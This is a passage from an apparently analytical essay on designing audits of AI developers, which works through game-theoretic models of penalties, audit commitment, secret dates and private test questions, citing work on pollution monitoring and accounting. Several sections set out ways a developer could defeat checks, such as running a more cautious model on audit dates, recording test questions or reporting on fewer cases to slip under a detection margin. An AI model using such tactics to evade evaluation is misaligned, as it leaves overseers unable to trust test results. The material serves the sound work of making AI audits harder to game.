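Large penalties can also encourage developers to spend money on defeating the checks, a problem that Malik described in 1990. Let *h* be the cost of making the auditor's checks useless. A developer that pays it gets *g* − *c* − *h* from falsifying, whatever the penalty and the audit rate. Suppose approval is worth 1, falsifying costs nothing, and *h* is 0.5. The developer then gains 0.5 even if the auditor checks everyone and the penalty is a million.

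*Audit and Remediation Strategies in the Presence of Evasion Capabilities* (Wang, de Véricourt and Sun, 2024) looks for the best response to this over time. In its model, a fault appears in a company's operations at a random moment, and only the company notices. The company can report the fault, repair it quietly or pay *h* to make it harder for checks to find. The authority decides when to check and pays for each check. It also decides how much of the repair bill a company must pay if it reports the fault, and covers the rest. The clothing company Levi's takes a similar approach with its suppliers. It ends the contract if a supplier hides a problem but helps to solve the problem if the supplier reports it.

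Wang and colleagues prove that the authority does best by getting the company to report at once, without hiding anything. The authority should set the fine for concealment as high as possible, although in equilibrium no company ever pays it. When evasion makes checks completely useless, the best policy repeats a cycle. In their numerical example, the maximum fine is 10, evasion costs 5, a check costs 2, faults arise at a rate of 0.2 per period and the discount rate is 1 per period. The cycle then works as follows:

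1. After a check that finds nothing, the authority carries out no checks for about 1.25 periods. A company that reports a fault pays 1.44 at the start of this interval, and the amount rises to 5 by the end.
2. The payment then stays at 5, and the authority checks at a random moment, after one more period on average.
3. If the check finds nothing, the payment drops back to 1.44 and the cycle starts again.

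The payment has to rise because a company would rather pay later than now. If it rises at the discount rate, waiting saves nothing. But it can't go above 5, or the company would pay for evasion instead. Once the payment stops rising, a company that delays its report for a short time saves money at a rate of θ*h*, where θ is the discount rate. To cancel this, the authority checks at the rate

θ*h*/(*F* − *h*)

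since a company that had planned to report for *h* pays *F* if a check comes first. In the example, this is one check per period.

The policy is cyclic because the authority can lower the payment only after a check. If it lowered the payment at any other time, a company with a fault would delay reporting it until the payment fell. A company that waits through a check gets caught, unless it has already paid for evasion, which costs at least as much as reporting. The lower payment then gives the authority another interval in which it doesn't need to check. The more a check costs, the longer this interval should be.

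The authority could also check on a known date, when the payment reaches 5. That would keep companies honest, but the authority would have to check every 1.25 periods instead of every 2.25 on average. Fixed dates are best only if repairing the fault costs at least as much as the maximum fine and evasion is imperfect and expensive. In the example, if checks still found half of the hidden faults, evasion would have to cost at least 4.5 for fixed dates to be best.

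When checks rarely find hidden faults, the authority relies mostly on low payments for reporting. As detection improves, the authority first checks more often, because checks deter better, and later less often, because fewer are enough. Its total cost falls throughout.

This policy is hard to apply to AI mainly because the regulator has to pay part of the repair costs. Waiving the fine isn't enough if the repair costs more than hiding the fault. That could easily be the case for a developer that would have to withdraw a profitable model, and a regulator is unlikely to compensate it for the lost revenue. The auditor would do better to make evasion harder, for example by sending its queries through ordinary customer accounts.

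Wang and colleagues extend the model to include outsiders, such as journalists or campaign groups, who sometimes discover the fault even after the company has paid for evasion. This works like a random check that costs the authority nothing and that the company can't defeat, so the authority can charge companies more when they report a fault without driving them to hide it. The road tests that exposed Volkswagen were a check of this kind.

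## Whether committing to a strategy in advance helps

The audit rates in the previous section deter falsification only if the auditor carries out the checks, and the auditor will be tempted to skip them once developers are honest. An auditor can commit in advance to a test, an audit rate or a decision rule, and some of these commitments help much more than others.

### Committing to an audit rate

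In the earlier example, approval is worth 1 to the developer, the penalty is 4, and falsification itself doesn't reduce the developer's payoff. Suppose also that each check lowers the auditor's payoff by 1 and always detects falsification, and that each falsified submission the auditor approves without a check lowers it by 10.

If the auditor decides whether to check each time a system passes, neither side can settle on always doing the same thing. When every pass is honest, the auditor loses 1 by checking and gains nothing, so it stops checking and developers start to falsify. When most passes are falsified, the auditor checks them all and developers stop. In equilibrium, the auditor checks 20% of passes, which leaves noncompliant developers with nothing to gain or lose by falsifying. Falsified submissions make up 10% of passes, so the auditor expects to lose 1 on every pass, whether it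 skips the check (0.1 × 10 = 1) or carries it out.

Now suppose the auditor commits in advance to checking slightly more than 20% of passes. The audit rate hardly changes, but developers stop falsifying results, and the auditor's only loss comes from the checks themselves, about 0.2 per pass. If 40 of 100 submitted systems are compliant, an auditor without commitment sees about 44 passes, four or five of them falsified, and loses 44 in total. An auditor that commits sees 40 passes, all honest, and loses 8.

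Without commitment, the auditor checks only because it suspects that some passes are falsified, so some falsification has to continue or the checks would stop. Raising the penalty doesn't change this. With a penalty of 99, the auditor checks only 1% of passes, but 10% are still falsified and it still loses 1 per pass. With commitment, the higher penalty reduces its loss per pass from 0.2 to 0.01. In this example, a heavier penalty helps the auditor only if it can commit.

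Cheaper checks help an auditor that can't commit. If a check costs 0.1, only 1% of passes are falsified submissions, and commitment saves the auditor 0.08 per pass. Commitment therefore matters less for detecting clear-cut model substitution, where a check can cost less than a dollar, than for comparing a developer's incident records with those of its customers. It matters most when a check costs more than the harm it would prevent. If a check costs 12, an auditor without commitment never checks, all 60 noncompliant developers falsify, and the auditor loses 600, compared with 96 if it is bound to check a fifth of passes.

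A random audit rate is hard to enforce, because one unchecked submission doesn't prove that the auditor broke its promise. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) gives the US Environmental Protection Agency as an example of an inspector that can't guarantee how often it will audit. Federal law fixes the emission standards, but the agency's audit rate depends on a budget that Congress sets every year and on priorities that change with the administration.

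### Committing to a test

In the first section's equilibrium example, with 40 compliant systems and 60 noncompliant ones, a plain pass mark gained the auditor nothing. A test that failed a random 60% of high scores kept developers honest. The auditor then approved 16 compliant systems, each worth 6, for a payoff of 0.96 per submission.

The auditor gets that payoff only if it sticks to the test results. Since nobody falsifies, the 24 high-scoring systems that fail the test are all compliant, and approving them would gain the auditor another 144. If it can look up the original scores or run the test again, it will approve them. But developers who expect this will falsify, and the auditor will again gain nothing.

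The auditor doesn't also have to promise to follow the test's results, because following them is in its own interest if it sees only "pass" or "fail". Approving a system that passes raises the auditor's payoff by 6. Of the 84 systems that fail, 24 are compliant, but the auditor can't tell which, so approving a failing system would lower its payoff by 2.6 on average.

Perez-Richet and Skreta prove that, in general, when falsification is hidden, an auditor that can commit to a test gains nothing by also committing to a decision rule. A decision rule can only assign a chance of approval to each score, and the test already does that. The auditor would ignore the test's results only if approving everyone or no one were better. But it could also have chosen a test that always gives the same result, so the best test is at least as good as either option.

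### A binding threat to reject

A binding decision rule is valuable when the auditor can observe falsification. In the earlier example, a developer had 30 compliant systems and 70 noncompliant ones, and falsification was free. The auditor gained 2 from approving a compliant system and lost 2 from approving a noncompliant one. Without a binding rule, the best test gave the auditor 0.46 per submission. With a binding rule to reject everything from a developer seen falsifying, the auditor gets 0.60, as much as if it could see each system's true safety.

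A rule committed to in advance can do more than a test when the auditor can see falsification, because the rule can punish it directly, whereas a test only processes what the developer submits. If falsification is hidden, the auditor can respond only to the test result, which the test already controls.

The threat is hard to carry out because it hurts the auditor too. Suppose the developer disguises ten noncompliant systems. Of the 40 systems that pass, 30 are compliant, so approving them all gives the auditor a payoff of 40. If the auditor carries out its threat, it gets nothing and keeps 30 compliant systems from the public. A developer that doubts the auditor's resolve can therefore falsify moderately and expect the auditor to back down.

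Committing to a strategy in advance helps less as the cost of falsification rises. It adds 0.14 per submission to the value of the best test when disguising a system has no cost, 0.10 when it costs 0.3, and nothing when it costs 1.

Committing in advance also makes an imperfect detector more useful to the auditor. Suppose the auditor sees the falsification plan 80% of the time and otherwise assumes that the developer was honest. A developer that disguises every noncompliant system then gets 100 approvals one time in five and none otherwise, an average of 20, compared with 30 for being honest. The auditor therefore gets the full 0.60 with an ordinary pass-fail test, whereas without a binding rule it got 0.36 from the adjusted three-result test. The threat deters this developer as long as the auditor sees the plan at least 70% of the time.

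False alarms reduce the benefit. If the detector wrongly flags 7% of honest developers, the auditor's payoff falls to 0.56, because the auditor must reject all 30 compliant systems whenever that happens, even though it knows the alarm is probably false.

### Giving a score less weight

Some decisions are a matter of degree, such as how widely a developer may release a model. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study such decisions when people differ in how well they can game a score and the decision maker doesn't know who is good at it. Applied to an audit, a developer's score is

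*x* = *η* + *mβγ*

where *η* is true safety, *γ* is the developer's gaming ability (unrelated to the falsification cost γ used earlier), *m* measures how easy the score is to manipulate, and *β* is the weight the auditor puts on the score. The more the score counts, the more developers inflate it.

The auditor wants its decision to match true safety, and its loss is the average squared gap between the two. It can subtract the average amount of inflation, so only the differences between developers cause trouble. If *m* is 1 and true safety and gaming ability are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1, the loss is

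(1 − *β*)² + *β*⁴

The first term is the loss from responding too little to real differences in safety, and the second is the loss from responding to differences in gaming.

An auditor that ignores gaming sets the weight at 1 and loses 1, which is no better than disregarding scores. An auditor that notices the gaming keeps adjusting the weight until it is the best response to the scores the auditor sees. That weight solves *β* = 1/(1 + *β*²), which gives about 0.68 and a loss of 0.318. An auditor that commits in advance chooses the weight that minimises the loss, given how developers will respond. That weight solves 2*β*³ + *β* = 1, which gives 0.59 and a loss of 0.289.

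Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.59 makes scores more informative because developers have less reason to inflate them. The share of variation in scores explained by true safety rises from 68% to 74%. The better information reduces the auditor's loss by 0.060, but giving the score less weight than is now optimal adds 0.031, so the loss falls by 0.029 overall.

Lowering the weight from 0.68 to 0.67 reduces the loss from poor information by 0.0064 and adds only 0.0004 to the loss from using that information badly. Frankel and Kartik use the same reasoning to show that the best weight to commit to is always below any positive weight the auditor would settle on without commitment.

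The auditor has an incentive to break its commitment to a weight of 0.59. Once developers have responded to that weight, the auditor's best choice is 0.74, which would reduce the loss to 0.258. But if developers expect the auditor to raise the weight, they will inflate their scores more, and the auditor will end up back at 0.68.

How much commitment helps depends on how much developers differ in their ability to game the score, and on whether those with less safe systems game it more. If gaming ability varies only a tenth as much as in the example, commitment reduces the loss by less than 1%. The gain can be very large if the developers with the least safe systems are also the most ready to game the score, which is plausible for developers that cut corners. In an extreme case, when the auditor gives the score a weight of 2, inflation halves the differences between scores, and the weight doubles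 them again, so the auditor recovers true safety almost perfectly. At a weight of 4, inflation removes nearly all the differences. An auditor that keeps adjusting its weight to the latest scores ends up near 4 and learns almost nothing about true safety.

The advice to reduce the score's weight can also be wrong when the work that raises scores makes systems safer, because the auditor may then want to increase the weight to encourage that work. Frankel and Kartik consider only decisions that rise linearly with the score, so their results don't apply directly to audits with a pass mark.

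This kind of commitment requires market power. If many companies each use the same public score to choose a model, no single company's choice affects how much developers game it. So each company does best by giving the score the weight it currently deserves, and together they end up at 0.68.

### Hiding the details from the decision maker

An auditor that can't commit to underweighting a measurement might have someone else do the scoring. Ball (2025), in *Scoring Strategic Agents*, studies an intermediary that combines several measurements into one score and passes only that score to the decision maker. The best score underweights some measurements to discourage manipulation and overweights others so that it is right on average. The decision maker prefers this score to seeing every measurement, because combining them partly solves its commitment problem.

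Suppose the auditor has a public test with the same gaming as above and a set of fresh questions that nobody can game but whose results have a random error with a variance of 1. A decision maker that sees both results gives the public test a weight of 0.59 and the fresh questions 0.21, and its loss is 0.205. If an intermediary instead combines the results with weights of 0.52 and 0.28 and reports only the combined score, the loss falls to 0.193. The decision maker might like to shift weight back to the public test, but it can't without the separate results. If the decision maker could commit fully, the loss would be 0.188.

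The arrangement would not work with only one measurement, because the decision maker could rescale the score to restore the weight it prefers. It also fails if the intermediary hands over the separate results on request.

### Using one commitment in place of another

Ahmadzadeh compares regulators that can commit to their decisions, their inspections, both or neither. In the model, a regulator sets an emission limit for each firm. Only the firm knows the strictest limit it can operate under, and it shuts down if the regulator sets a stricter one. The regulator wants each firm to operate under the strictest limit it can. It can't impose fines, but it can pay for an inspection that reveals that limit.

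Suppose the strictest limits that firms can bear are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with higher limits allowing more pollution. A firm in operation is worth 1 to the regulator, minus the square of the gap between its actual limit and the strictest it could bear. Each inspection reduces the regulator's payoff by 0.25. The best policy without random inspections gives a limit of 0.5 to every firm that accepts it. The other firms ask for an inspection and then receive the strictest limit they can bear. The regulator's average payoff is 0.833 per firm.

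The regulator will want to skip these inspections. A firm that asks for one must need a limit between 0.5 and 1. Inspecting it is worth 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 to the regulator, while allowing it a limit of 1 without inspecting is worth 0.917 on average. But if the regulator did that, every firm would ask for an inspection to get the looser limit.

The regulator can fix this by committing only to its decisions, without promising any inspections. It announces that if a firm asks for an inspection and doesn't get one, the firm will face a limit so strict that it has to shut down. Skipping the inspection is then worth 0 to the regulator instead of 0.917, so the regulator carries it out.

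In this example, a regulator that can commit only to inspections also gets 0.833. One that can't commit to anything gets 0.783, because it has to put nearly all firms in the inspected group to make inspecting them worthwhile. Committing to inspections is less effective if some firms are worth less than the cost of inspecting them. The regulator would like to turn these firms away, but unless it can commit to doing so, it may prefer to offer them a looser limit. It therefore has to inspect some of them to make turning away the rest credible.

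A regulator that can commit to both its inspections and its limits does better still by inspecting at random and rewarding firms it finds to be honest with a looser limit than they need. This reward is hard to promise, because the regulator has no reason to grant it once it knows the truth. Governments can also be too lenient after verification. Ahmadzadeh cites the first phase of the European Union's emissions trading system, from 2005 to 2007, which had strict rules for verifying emissions. Under pressure from industry, governments then handed out so many free allowances that the carbon price fell almost to zero.

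An AI auditor could use a similar rule to make random checks credible. A public lottery could select a fifth of passing systems, and the auditor could be barred from approving them unchecked. If approving a compliant system is worth 6 to the auditor and a check costs 1, it would rather check than lose the approval. The auditor might still want to waive the rule when a popular model was waiting, but a waiver would be obvious, unlike a slightly lower audit rate.

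These results assume that inspections always reveal the truth. Ahmadzadeh contrasts them with a 1989 model by Banks, in which inspections sometimes fail and the inspector can't commit to anything. In that model's only equilibrium, the inspected party reveals no information. Commitment may therefore matter more in AI audits, where many checks are unreliable.

### Fixed rules or professional judgment

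Committing to an audit rate prevents the auditor from using what it learns later. *Audit the Auditors* (Gao, Lu and Yang, 2026) examines this trade-off in American accounting. Accounting firms used to review each other's work, but since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a public board has inspected the audits of listed companies. The paper's model assumes that peer reviewers have the expertise to judge which audits look suspicious but can't commit in advance, while public inspectors can commit but lack that expertise.

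In the model, an accountant examines a project that is equally likely to be good or bad. More effort makes the accountant more likely to catch a bad project, but effort is costly. An overseer can then check a favourable opinion. If the overseer finds that the accountant approved a bad project, the accountant pays a penalty and the investment doesn't go ahead.

For example, suppose costs rise with the square of effort. A perfect audit would cost the accountant 62.5% of the penalty, and certain verification would cost the overseer 62.5% of the harm from a bad investment. The table shows the loss, including the cost of verification, as a share of that harm.

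| Overseer | Accountant catches a bad project | Overseer exposes a wrong opinion | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No commitment, no private information | 15% | 37% | 0.348 |
| Commitment, no private information | 19% | 48% | 0.340 |
| No commitment, perfect private information | 32% | 80% | 0.204 |

Without private information, the overseer has little reason to verify a favourable opinion, because most of these opinions are correct. If the overseer commits to a strategy in advance, it verifies more, so the accountant works harder. But private information is more useful than commitment in this example, because it lets the overseer concentrate on bad projects and so gives the accountant a stronger reason to catch them.

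Gao, Lu and Yang prove that judgment is better than commitment once the overseer's private information is good enough. An overseer that learns the truth only 5% of the time, and otherwise learns nothing, does about as well as with commitment. In this version of the model, the break-even point is never above 12.5% for any penalty and verification cost the model allows.

Commitment reduced the loss by 80% in the inspection example at the start of this section but by only 2% here, mainly because the audited parties respond differently. Every developer in the inspection example stops falsifying at an audit rate just above 20%, while the accountant works only slightly harder when the overseer verifies more. Whether to build a special model for the test is closer to the developer's choice of whether to falsify, and how thoroughly an outside auditor examines a model is closer to the accountant's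 choice of how hard to work.

Committing to a strategy in advance becomes more attractive when verification is expensive or when the accountant responds strongly to penalties. An auditor that cannot tell which incident records look suspicious would gain from a fixed audit rate. If it has reports from former employees, or log-probabilities that show which AI models have changed, it should be free to follow them up. The audit model leaves out a likely weakness of peer review, which is that reviewers may go easy on colleagues who will later review them.

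### When commitment does harm

An auditor can commit to the wrong audit rate. Suppose it binds itself to check just over 20% of passes because the penalty is 4, but the developers are start-ups that can lose only 0.4 before going bankrupt. All 60 noncompliant developers then falsify. Since the auditor can't respond by checking more, it loses about 5 per pass. Without commitment, it would raise its audit rate to 71%, the share of falsified passes would fall to 10%, and it would lose 1 per pass.

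A commitment that developers don't believe does the same damage. If they expect the auditor to check only 10% of passes, they all falsify, even if it actually checks a little over 20%. The auditor then pays for checks that deter nobody, and its commitment prevents it from checking more while developers learn to believe it.

The auditor can avoid most of this risk by committing to a minimum audit rate instead of an exact one. If the penalty really is 4, a minimum just above 20% keeps developers honest, and the auditor loses only 0.2 per pass. If developers can lose no more than 0.4, the auditor notices that too many systems are passing and checks more of them, so it loses 1 instead of 5. A minimum also leaves the auditor free to act on a tip, and it makes the threat of audits easier to believe because the auditor can no longer choose to check less.

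## How much of the strategy to publish

An auditor that has committed to checking a fifth of all passing submissions still has to decide what to tell developers about the checks. It could publish the audit rate, the audit dates, the test questions and its method for detecting falsification, or keep some of these private. An audit rate deters only developers who believe in it, which is a good reason to publish it. Publishing the dates, however, would let developers know when they can falsify safely.

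### Audit dates

Suppose a developer reports to the auditor twice a year for six years, and the auditor can check only four of the twelve reports. If the auditor publishes the four dates, the developer can falsify the other eight reports, and no penalty will deter it because those reports will never be checked.

If the auditor instead draws the four dates at random and keeps them private, each of the twelve reports has a one in three chance of being checked. When falsifying a report requires no resources and the penalty for each false report is four times what the developer would gain by lying, a 20% chance of a check is enough to deter it, so the same four checks now protect all twelve reports.

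A developer that falsifies *k* of the twelve reports escapes only if all four checks fall on the others. If a check always exposes a false report, the probability of escape is

C(12 − *k*, 4) / C(12, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four reports out of *n*. This comes to 67% for one false report, about 25% for three and 0.2% for eight.

Even if the dates are private, a developer that knows there will be exactly four checks can safely falsify any report after the fourth. On average, 1.6 reports remain at that point. The auditor can avoid this by giving each report an independent one in three chance of being checked, but it will then need more than four checks about 37% of the time.

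*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates repeated audits of this kind. Its six-month reporting cycle comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. In each of 12 rounds, the audited company reports a rate and the number of cases it is based on, and the auditor may compare the reported rate with the true one.

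The tests covered five reporting strategies. The company could repeat its figure from two rounds earlier, add five percentage points to every report, or produce five plausible estimates and report the highest. It could also add five points while reporting on fewer cases, or add five points only when no check was due. The company knew the dates of all scheduled checks. For three of these strategies, the table shows the average number of rounds each of five audit policies took to expose the strategy.

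| Audit policy | Always adds 5 points | Adds 5 points except on audit dates | Adds 5 points and reports on 100 cases instead of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check, in the sixth round | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| A check every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Checks in four random rounds | 1.3 | Never | Never |
| A check every third round, with at least 500 cases required | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
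| Two scheduled checks, then one every round after a gap above 4 points | 4.0 | Never | Never |

Checks every third round took 2.7 rounds on average to expose the company that reported the highest of five estimates. Repeating old figures hardly biased the reports, because the true rate was as likely to rise as to fall.

Drawing the dates at random didn't help while the company could see the result of the draw. Checking more often after a suspicious report also failed, because a company that is honest on the two scheduled dates never arouses suspicion.

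Burnat and Davidson then kept the random dates private. In all 30 simulated runs, the auditor exposed a company that always added five points, after 1.3 rounds on average. Another company guessed four dates and was honest only on those. The auditor exposed it in every run too, after 2.1 rounds on average. By the formula above, such a company would have a 1 in 495 chance of escaping.

These results show how much a company loses when it no longer knows the dates, but not how companies would respond. The simulation uses only synthetic data, assigns no payoffs to either side, and does not solve for an equilibrium. A cautious developer, for example, might falsify a single report, which would escape detection two times out of three.

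### Air pollution on unwatched days

Many US air monitors measure particle pollution only every sixth day to save money. For decades, the Environmental Protection Agency published the monitoring dates, putting the next year's calendar on its website each year. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou 2021) used satellite data to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 of these sites from 2001 to 2013.

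Pollution was on average 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. The gap was more than 7% when the county's fine-particle pollution in the previous month had been above the annual legal standard, and there was no gap when it had been far below.

Few other influences on pollution follow a six-day cycle, and Zou's other tests point to a strategic response. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, or around monitors for pollutants without a legal limit. Where monitoring sites closed, a 2.1% gap disappeared because pollution rose on the former monitoring days. Polluters therefore seem to have cut back on those days without polluting more on other days to compensate.

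Local governments may have helped, since across 346 areas they were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask residents to pollute less, for example by driving less. The governments had a reason to time the warnings this way, because their areas would face costly restrictions if measured pollution broke the federal standard.

An AI developer could do much the same by running a more cautious model on audit dates. Zou's results suggest that developers close to failing would be most likely to do this, and an average over all developers would hide how much they did it. But every site followed a public calendar, so the study can't show how much better secret dates would have worked.

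Checking more often is an alternative to secrecy. The gap Zou found around sites that measured every third day was less than 0.3%, too small to distinguish from chance. But the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) found that fine-particle pollution was about 9% higher when such sites were offline, which casts doubt on this solution.

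The Inspector General named the published calendar as a possible cause, and the agency agreed to restrict its distribution. But pollution was also about 4% higher when daily monitoring sites were offline, and those sites have no scheduled off-days for a polluter to look up. The evaluation also suggested that the local agencies that run the monitors might switch them off when they expect bad air, but it did not establish malicious behaviour at any particular site.

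Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested more than 1,300 pollution monitors and found 14 metropolitan areas with clusters of monitors that tended to shut down when local governments had issued pollution alerts. One monitor in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on alert days. Secret dates can't prevent this kind of falsification, because whoever runs the monitor decides what it records. An AI developer that keeps its own incident logs likewise decides what goes into them.

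Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak compared predictable and unpredictable inspections in a randomised trial among Chilean market vendors who sold fish illegally during a seasonal ban. Mystery shoppers recorded whether the vendors were still selling the fish. Predictable inspections worked less well because vendors learned to get around them. Frequent inspections had the same drawback, since they gave vendors more chances to learn how inspectors worked. An auditor that checks AI developers often should therefore also vary its methods.

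### When too few checks are available

Secrecy can waste audits when the auditor has too few to deter every firm. Suppose the auditor can audit two of twenty firms, and a firm reports honestly if its chance of being audited is at least 20% and falsifies otherwise. If the auditor secretly picks two firms from all twenty, each faces a 10% chance and all of them falsify. If it announces that it will pick both from ten named firms, those ten each face a 20% chance and report honestly, while the other ten falsify as they would have under secrecy.

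With four audits, secrecy is better. Each of the twenty firms then faces a 20% chance of being audited, which is enough to deter them all from falsifying. If the auditor named ten firms, each of those would face a 40% chance, twice what is needed to deter them, while the other ten could falsify freely.

*Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (Lazear, 2006) uses the policing of speeding drivers to make a similar argument about exams. It argues that incentives should be concentrated on people who find it hard to do what the authority wants. Police forces sometimes use crackdowns, which are announced periods of intense enforcement at seemingly arbitrary times or places. *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) shows that random crackdowns can be part of the best policing strategy and finds support for its theory in Belgian traffic data.

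An AI auditor could name the developers whose systems would do the most harm if they were unsafe, but it would then be publicly admitting that it isn't watching the others. It should also consider how much each firm has to lose. The start-ups in an earlier example needed an audit rate of 71%, so two audits would deter only two of them.

### Learning the audit rate from experience

An auditor can't keep its audit rate secret for long from a developer it deals with repeatedly. Lukyanov (2026), in *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap*, studies a firm that doesn't know whether its inspector has the capacity to audit. Each period without an audit makes the firm more inclined to think the inspector lacks that capacity.

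Suppose a properly staffed auditor checks a developer in 30% of periods and an understaffed one in 5%. The developer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that its auditor is understaffed, so it expects an audit rate of 25%. After four periods without an audit, Bayes' rule raises that chance to 46%, and the expected audit rate falls to 18.5%. If the developer stays honest only when it expects a rate of at least 20%, it now falsifies. Even a properly staffed auditor has a 24% chance of doing no audits in four periods.

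Lukyanov calls this a capacity trap, because a capable inspector may work as hard as it can and still not deter the firm. The trap isn't inevitable, since even an audit that finds nothing shows the firm that the inspector can carry one out. The result covers particular sequences of missed audits and doesn't predict how often those sequences would occur.

Publishing the audit rate helps if the developer has reason to believe it. The auditor could also publish how many audits it did across all developers each year, including those that found nothing. A developer that hadn't been checked for four periods could then see that others had. A list of penalties alone would not be enough, because it would be short both if developers were honest and if the auditor had stopped checking.

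A guaranteed minimum audit rate offers stronger protection. If even an understaffed auditor had to check 20% of the time, the expected audit rate could not fall below 20%, however many audits in a row were missed.

### Public and private test questions

The questions raise the same issue as the twenty firms. Suppose there are 100 kinds of harmful request, the auditor tests ten of them, and a developer loses $1 million for each tested kind on which its model fails. If the developer doesn't know which ten will be tested, each kind it leaves unfixed costs it an expected $100,000.

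| Cost of making the model safe on one kind of request | Kinds fixed if the ten are secret | Kinds fixed if the ten are public |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 100 | 10 |
| $300,000 | 0 | 10 |

Secrecy works much better when safety work is cheap, but when the work is expensive, publishing the list at least gets ten problems fixed. Lazear similarly concludes that students who find learning difficult should know exactly what the test requires.

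This assumes that the developer fixes the problem instead of training its model on the test questions. The auditor can make such training harder by publishing the kinds of request it will test, with a few examples, and keeping the actual questions private.

Suppose training on a question makes a model refuse that question every time but has no effect on others. To raise the model's score from 84% to the 90% pass mark, the developer has to recover six of the sixteen points the model loses, so it needs to see 37.5% of the questions, or 150 on a 400-question test. If the model's true refusal rate is 89%, the developer needs to see only about 36. A small leak is therefore most useful to developers just below the pass mark.

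Private questions also become less effective with reuse when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can record them. If the auditor draws 400 questions at random from a bank of 10,000 for each audit, a developer that records them will have 4% of the bank after the first audit and about 11.5% after three. That is enough to raise an expected score of 89% above 90%. Raising an expected score of 84% above 90% would take twelve audits.

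The auditor therefore has to keep adding questions. It can publish retired questions so that outsiders can look for ambiguous or badly marked ones. If all the questions were public, outsiders could check them before the auditor made its decision. Checking early matters more when the questions require difficult expert judgment.

### Announcing what the audit will focus on

A developer can respond to what an auditor says it will examine, even without seeing any questions. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* models a developer that divides its safety work among several kinds of harm. The auditor announces how closely it will measure and follow up on each kind, and the developer puts more work into the kinds where harm is most likely to count against it.

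One of the paper's examples has three kinds of harm, each starting at 1. If the auditor gives all of them equal attention, the developer reduces each to 0.84, for a total of 2.51. If the auditor concentrates on one, that harm falls to 0.69, but the other two fall only to 0.95, so the total is 2.59.

The paper doesn't compare this with a secret focus, but its formulas can be used to do so. If the auditor still concentrates on one kind of harm but picks it at random and keeps the choice secret, the developer treats all three kinds alike and reduces each to about 0.83, for a total of 2.50. Secrecy is slightly better here because it keeps the developer from neglecting the harms that will get less attention.

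The answer changes if one kind of harm matters three times as much as each of the others. The auditor then does better by announcing that it will focus on the most serious harm, which gives a weighted total of 3.97, than by using the secret lottery, which gives 4.17. The announcement tells the developer where to work, and this benefit outweighs the drop in the developer's work elsewhere.

These differences are modest and depend on the assumed costs of safety work. The paper's proof that an uneven focus makes matters worse covers only a symmetric case with two kinds of harm, where the auditor cares at least as much about the harm it overlooks in the less visible kind as in the more visible kind. The paper does not test whether real developers respond this way.

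### Exact standards and vague guidance

An auditor may also have to decide how much to reveal about what it will accept. *The Gatekeeping Expert's Dilemma* (Matsuno, 2025) models a company manager who wants to report the highest possible value for an asset. The auditor knows the appropriate value and can reject the report, but can't commit in advance to what it will say or accept.

In Matsuno's example, the appropriate value is equally likely to be anywhere from 1 to 9. If the auditor accepts a report, its loss is the square of the difference between the reported value and the appropriate one. Its loss from rejecting a report is 1, so it accepts any reported value within 1 of the appropriate one.

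If the auditor reveals that the appropriate value is 5, the manager reports 6, the highest figure the auditor will accept. The auditor's loss is then 1, the same as if it had rejected the report. If the auditor doesn't reveal the value, the manager reports 8. The auditor has to reject this report three-quarters of the time, but its average loss is only 5/6.

Vague guidance works better. Suppose the auditor says only whether the value lies between 1 and 2, between 2 and 5, or between 5 and 9. The manager reports 2, 4 or 8 respectively, and the average loss falls to 7/12. With five equal ranges, the loss is only about 0.25, because the manager learns enough to always make an acceptable report but not enough to find the auditor's exact limit.

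This result fits audits that depend on expert judgment, for example about how strong a claim a safety report can make. An auditor could tell the developer which claims are broadly defensible without revealing the most favorable wording it would accept. But Matsuno's manager has no private information about the asset, whereas an AI developer often knows more about its model than the auditor does.

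A pass mark that allows for falsification has to be public. In the uniform example at γ = 2, the best pass mark is 1. A compliant developer at 0.5 that thinks the mark is 0 will submit honestly, and the auditor will reject it.

Under the falsification-proof rule, the auditor can publish each score's chance of approval and hide the pass mark. At γ = 1.5, the auditor would draw a secret mark between −1 and 1 for each submission, usually close to the baseline, so that each score passes as often as the rule requires. But if the auditor drew the mark before the developer submitted and the mark leaked, a developer just below it could fake the difference with almost no effort.

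### Detection methods

Some detection rules are easy to evade once the developer knows them. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, the auditor flags a report if the reported rate *p* differs from the true rate by more than

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

where *n* is the number of cases behind the report. This margin allows for sampling error. For a rate of 50%, it is 3.1 points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100. The auditor therefore flags a five-point misreport based on 1,000 cases but not one based on 100, so the developer can escape by reporting on fewer cases.

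Hiding the formula would give little protection, because it is standard statistics and a competent developer could guess it. The auditor would do better to require at least 500 cases, which reduces the margin to 4.4 points. A developer that knows about this minimum can't exploit it, because the only way to comply is to supply enough cases. But honest developers with fewer than 500 cases couldn't meet the requirement, so the auditor needs another way to assess them.

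Publishing a method also lets outsiders find its faults. When Burnat and Davidson simulated honest companies whose reports contained ordinary sampling error, four checks wrongly flagged 16.5% to 19.5% of them at least once. A stricter threshold reduced this to 6.5% or less. But with checks every third round, it also increased the time needed to detect companies that reported the highest of five estimates, from 2.7 to 4.2 rounds.

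When testing for model substitution, the auditor can publish its statistical test and error rates but hide which customer accounts it uses and what it will ask, so that the developer can't recognise its requests. A developer that knows the test may still keep substitution just below the level the test can detect.

How much to reveal about a detector's strength is a separate question. Tan (2023), cited by Lukyanov, studied information about monitoring capability. Suppose the auditor checks 40% of passes, falsification is free and the penalty is 4, so a check has to catch a falsifier at least half the time to deter falsification. The auditor has a new detector, which is equally likely to turn out strong or weak.

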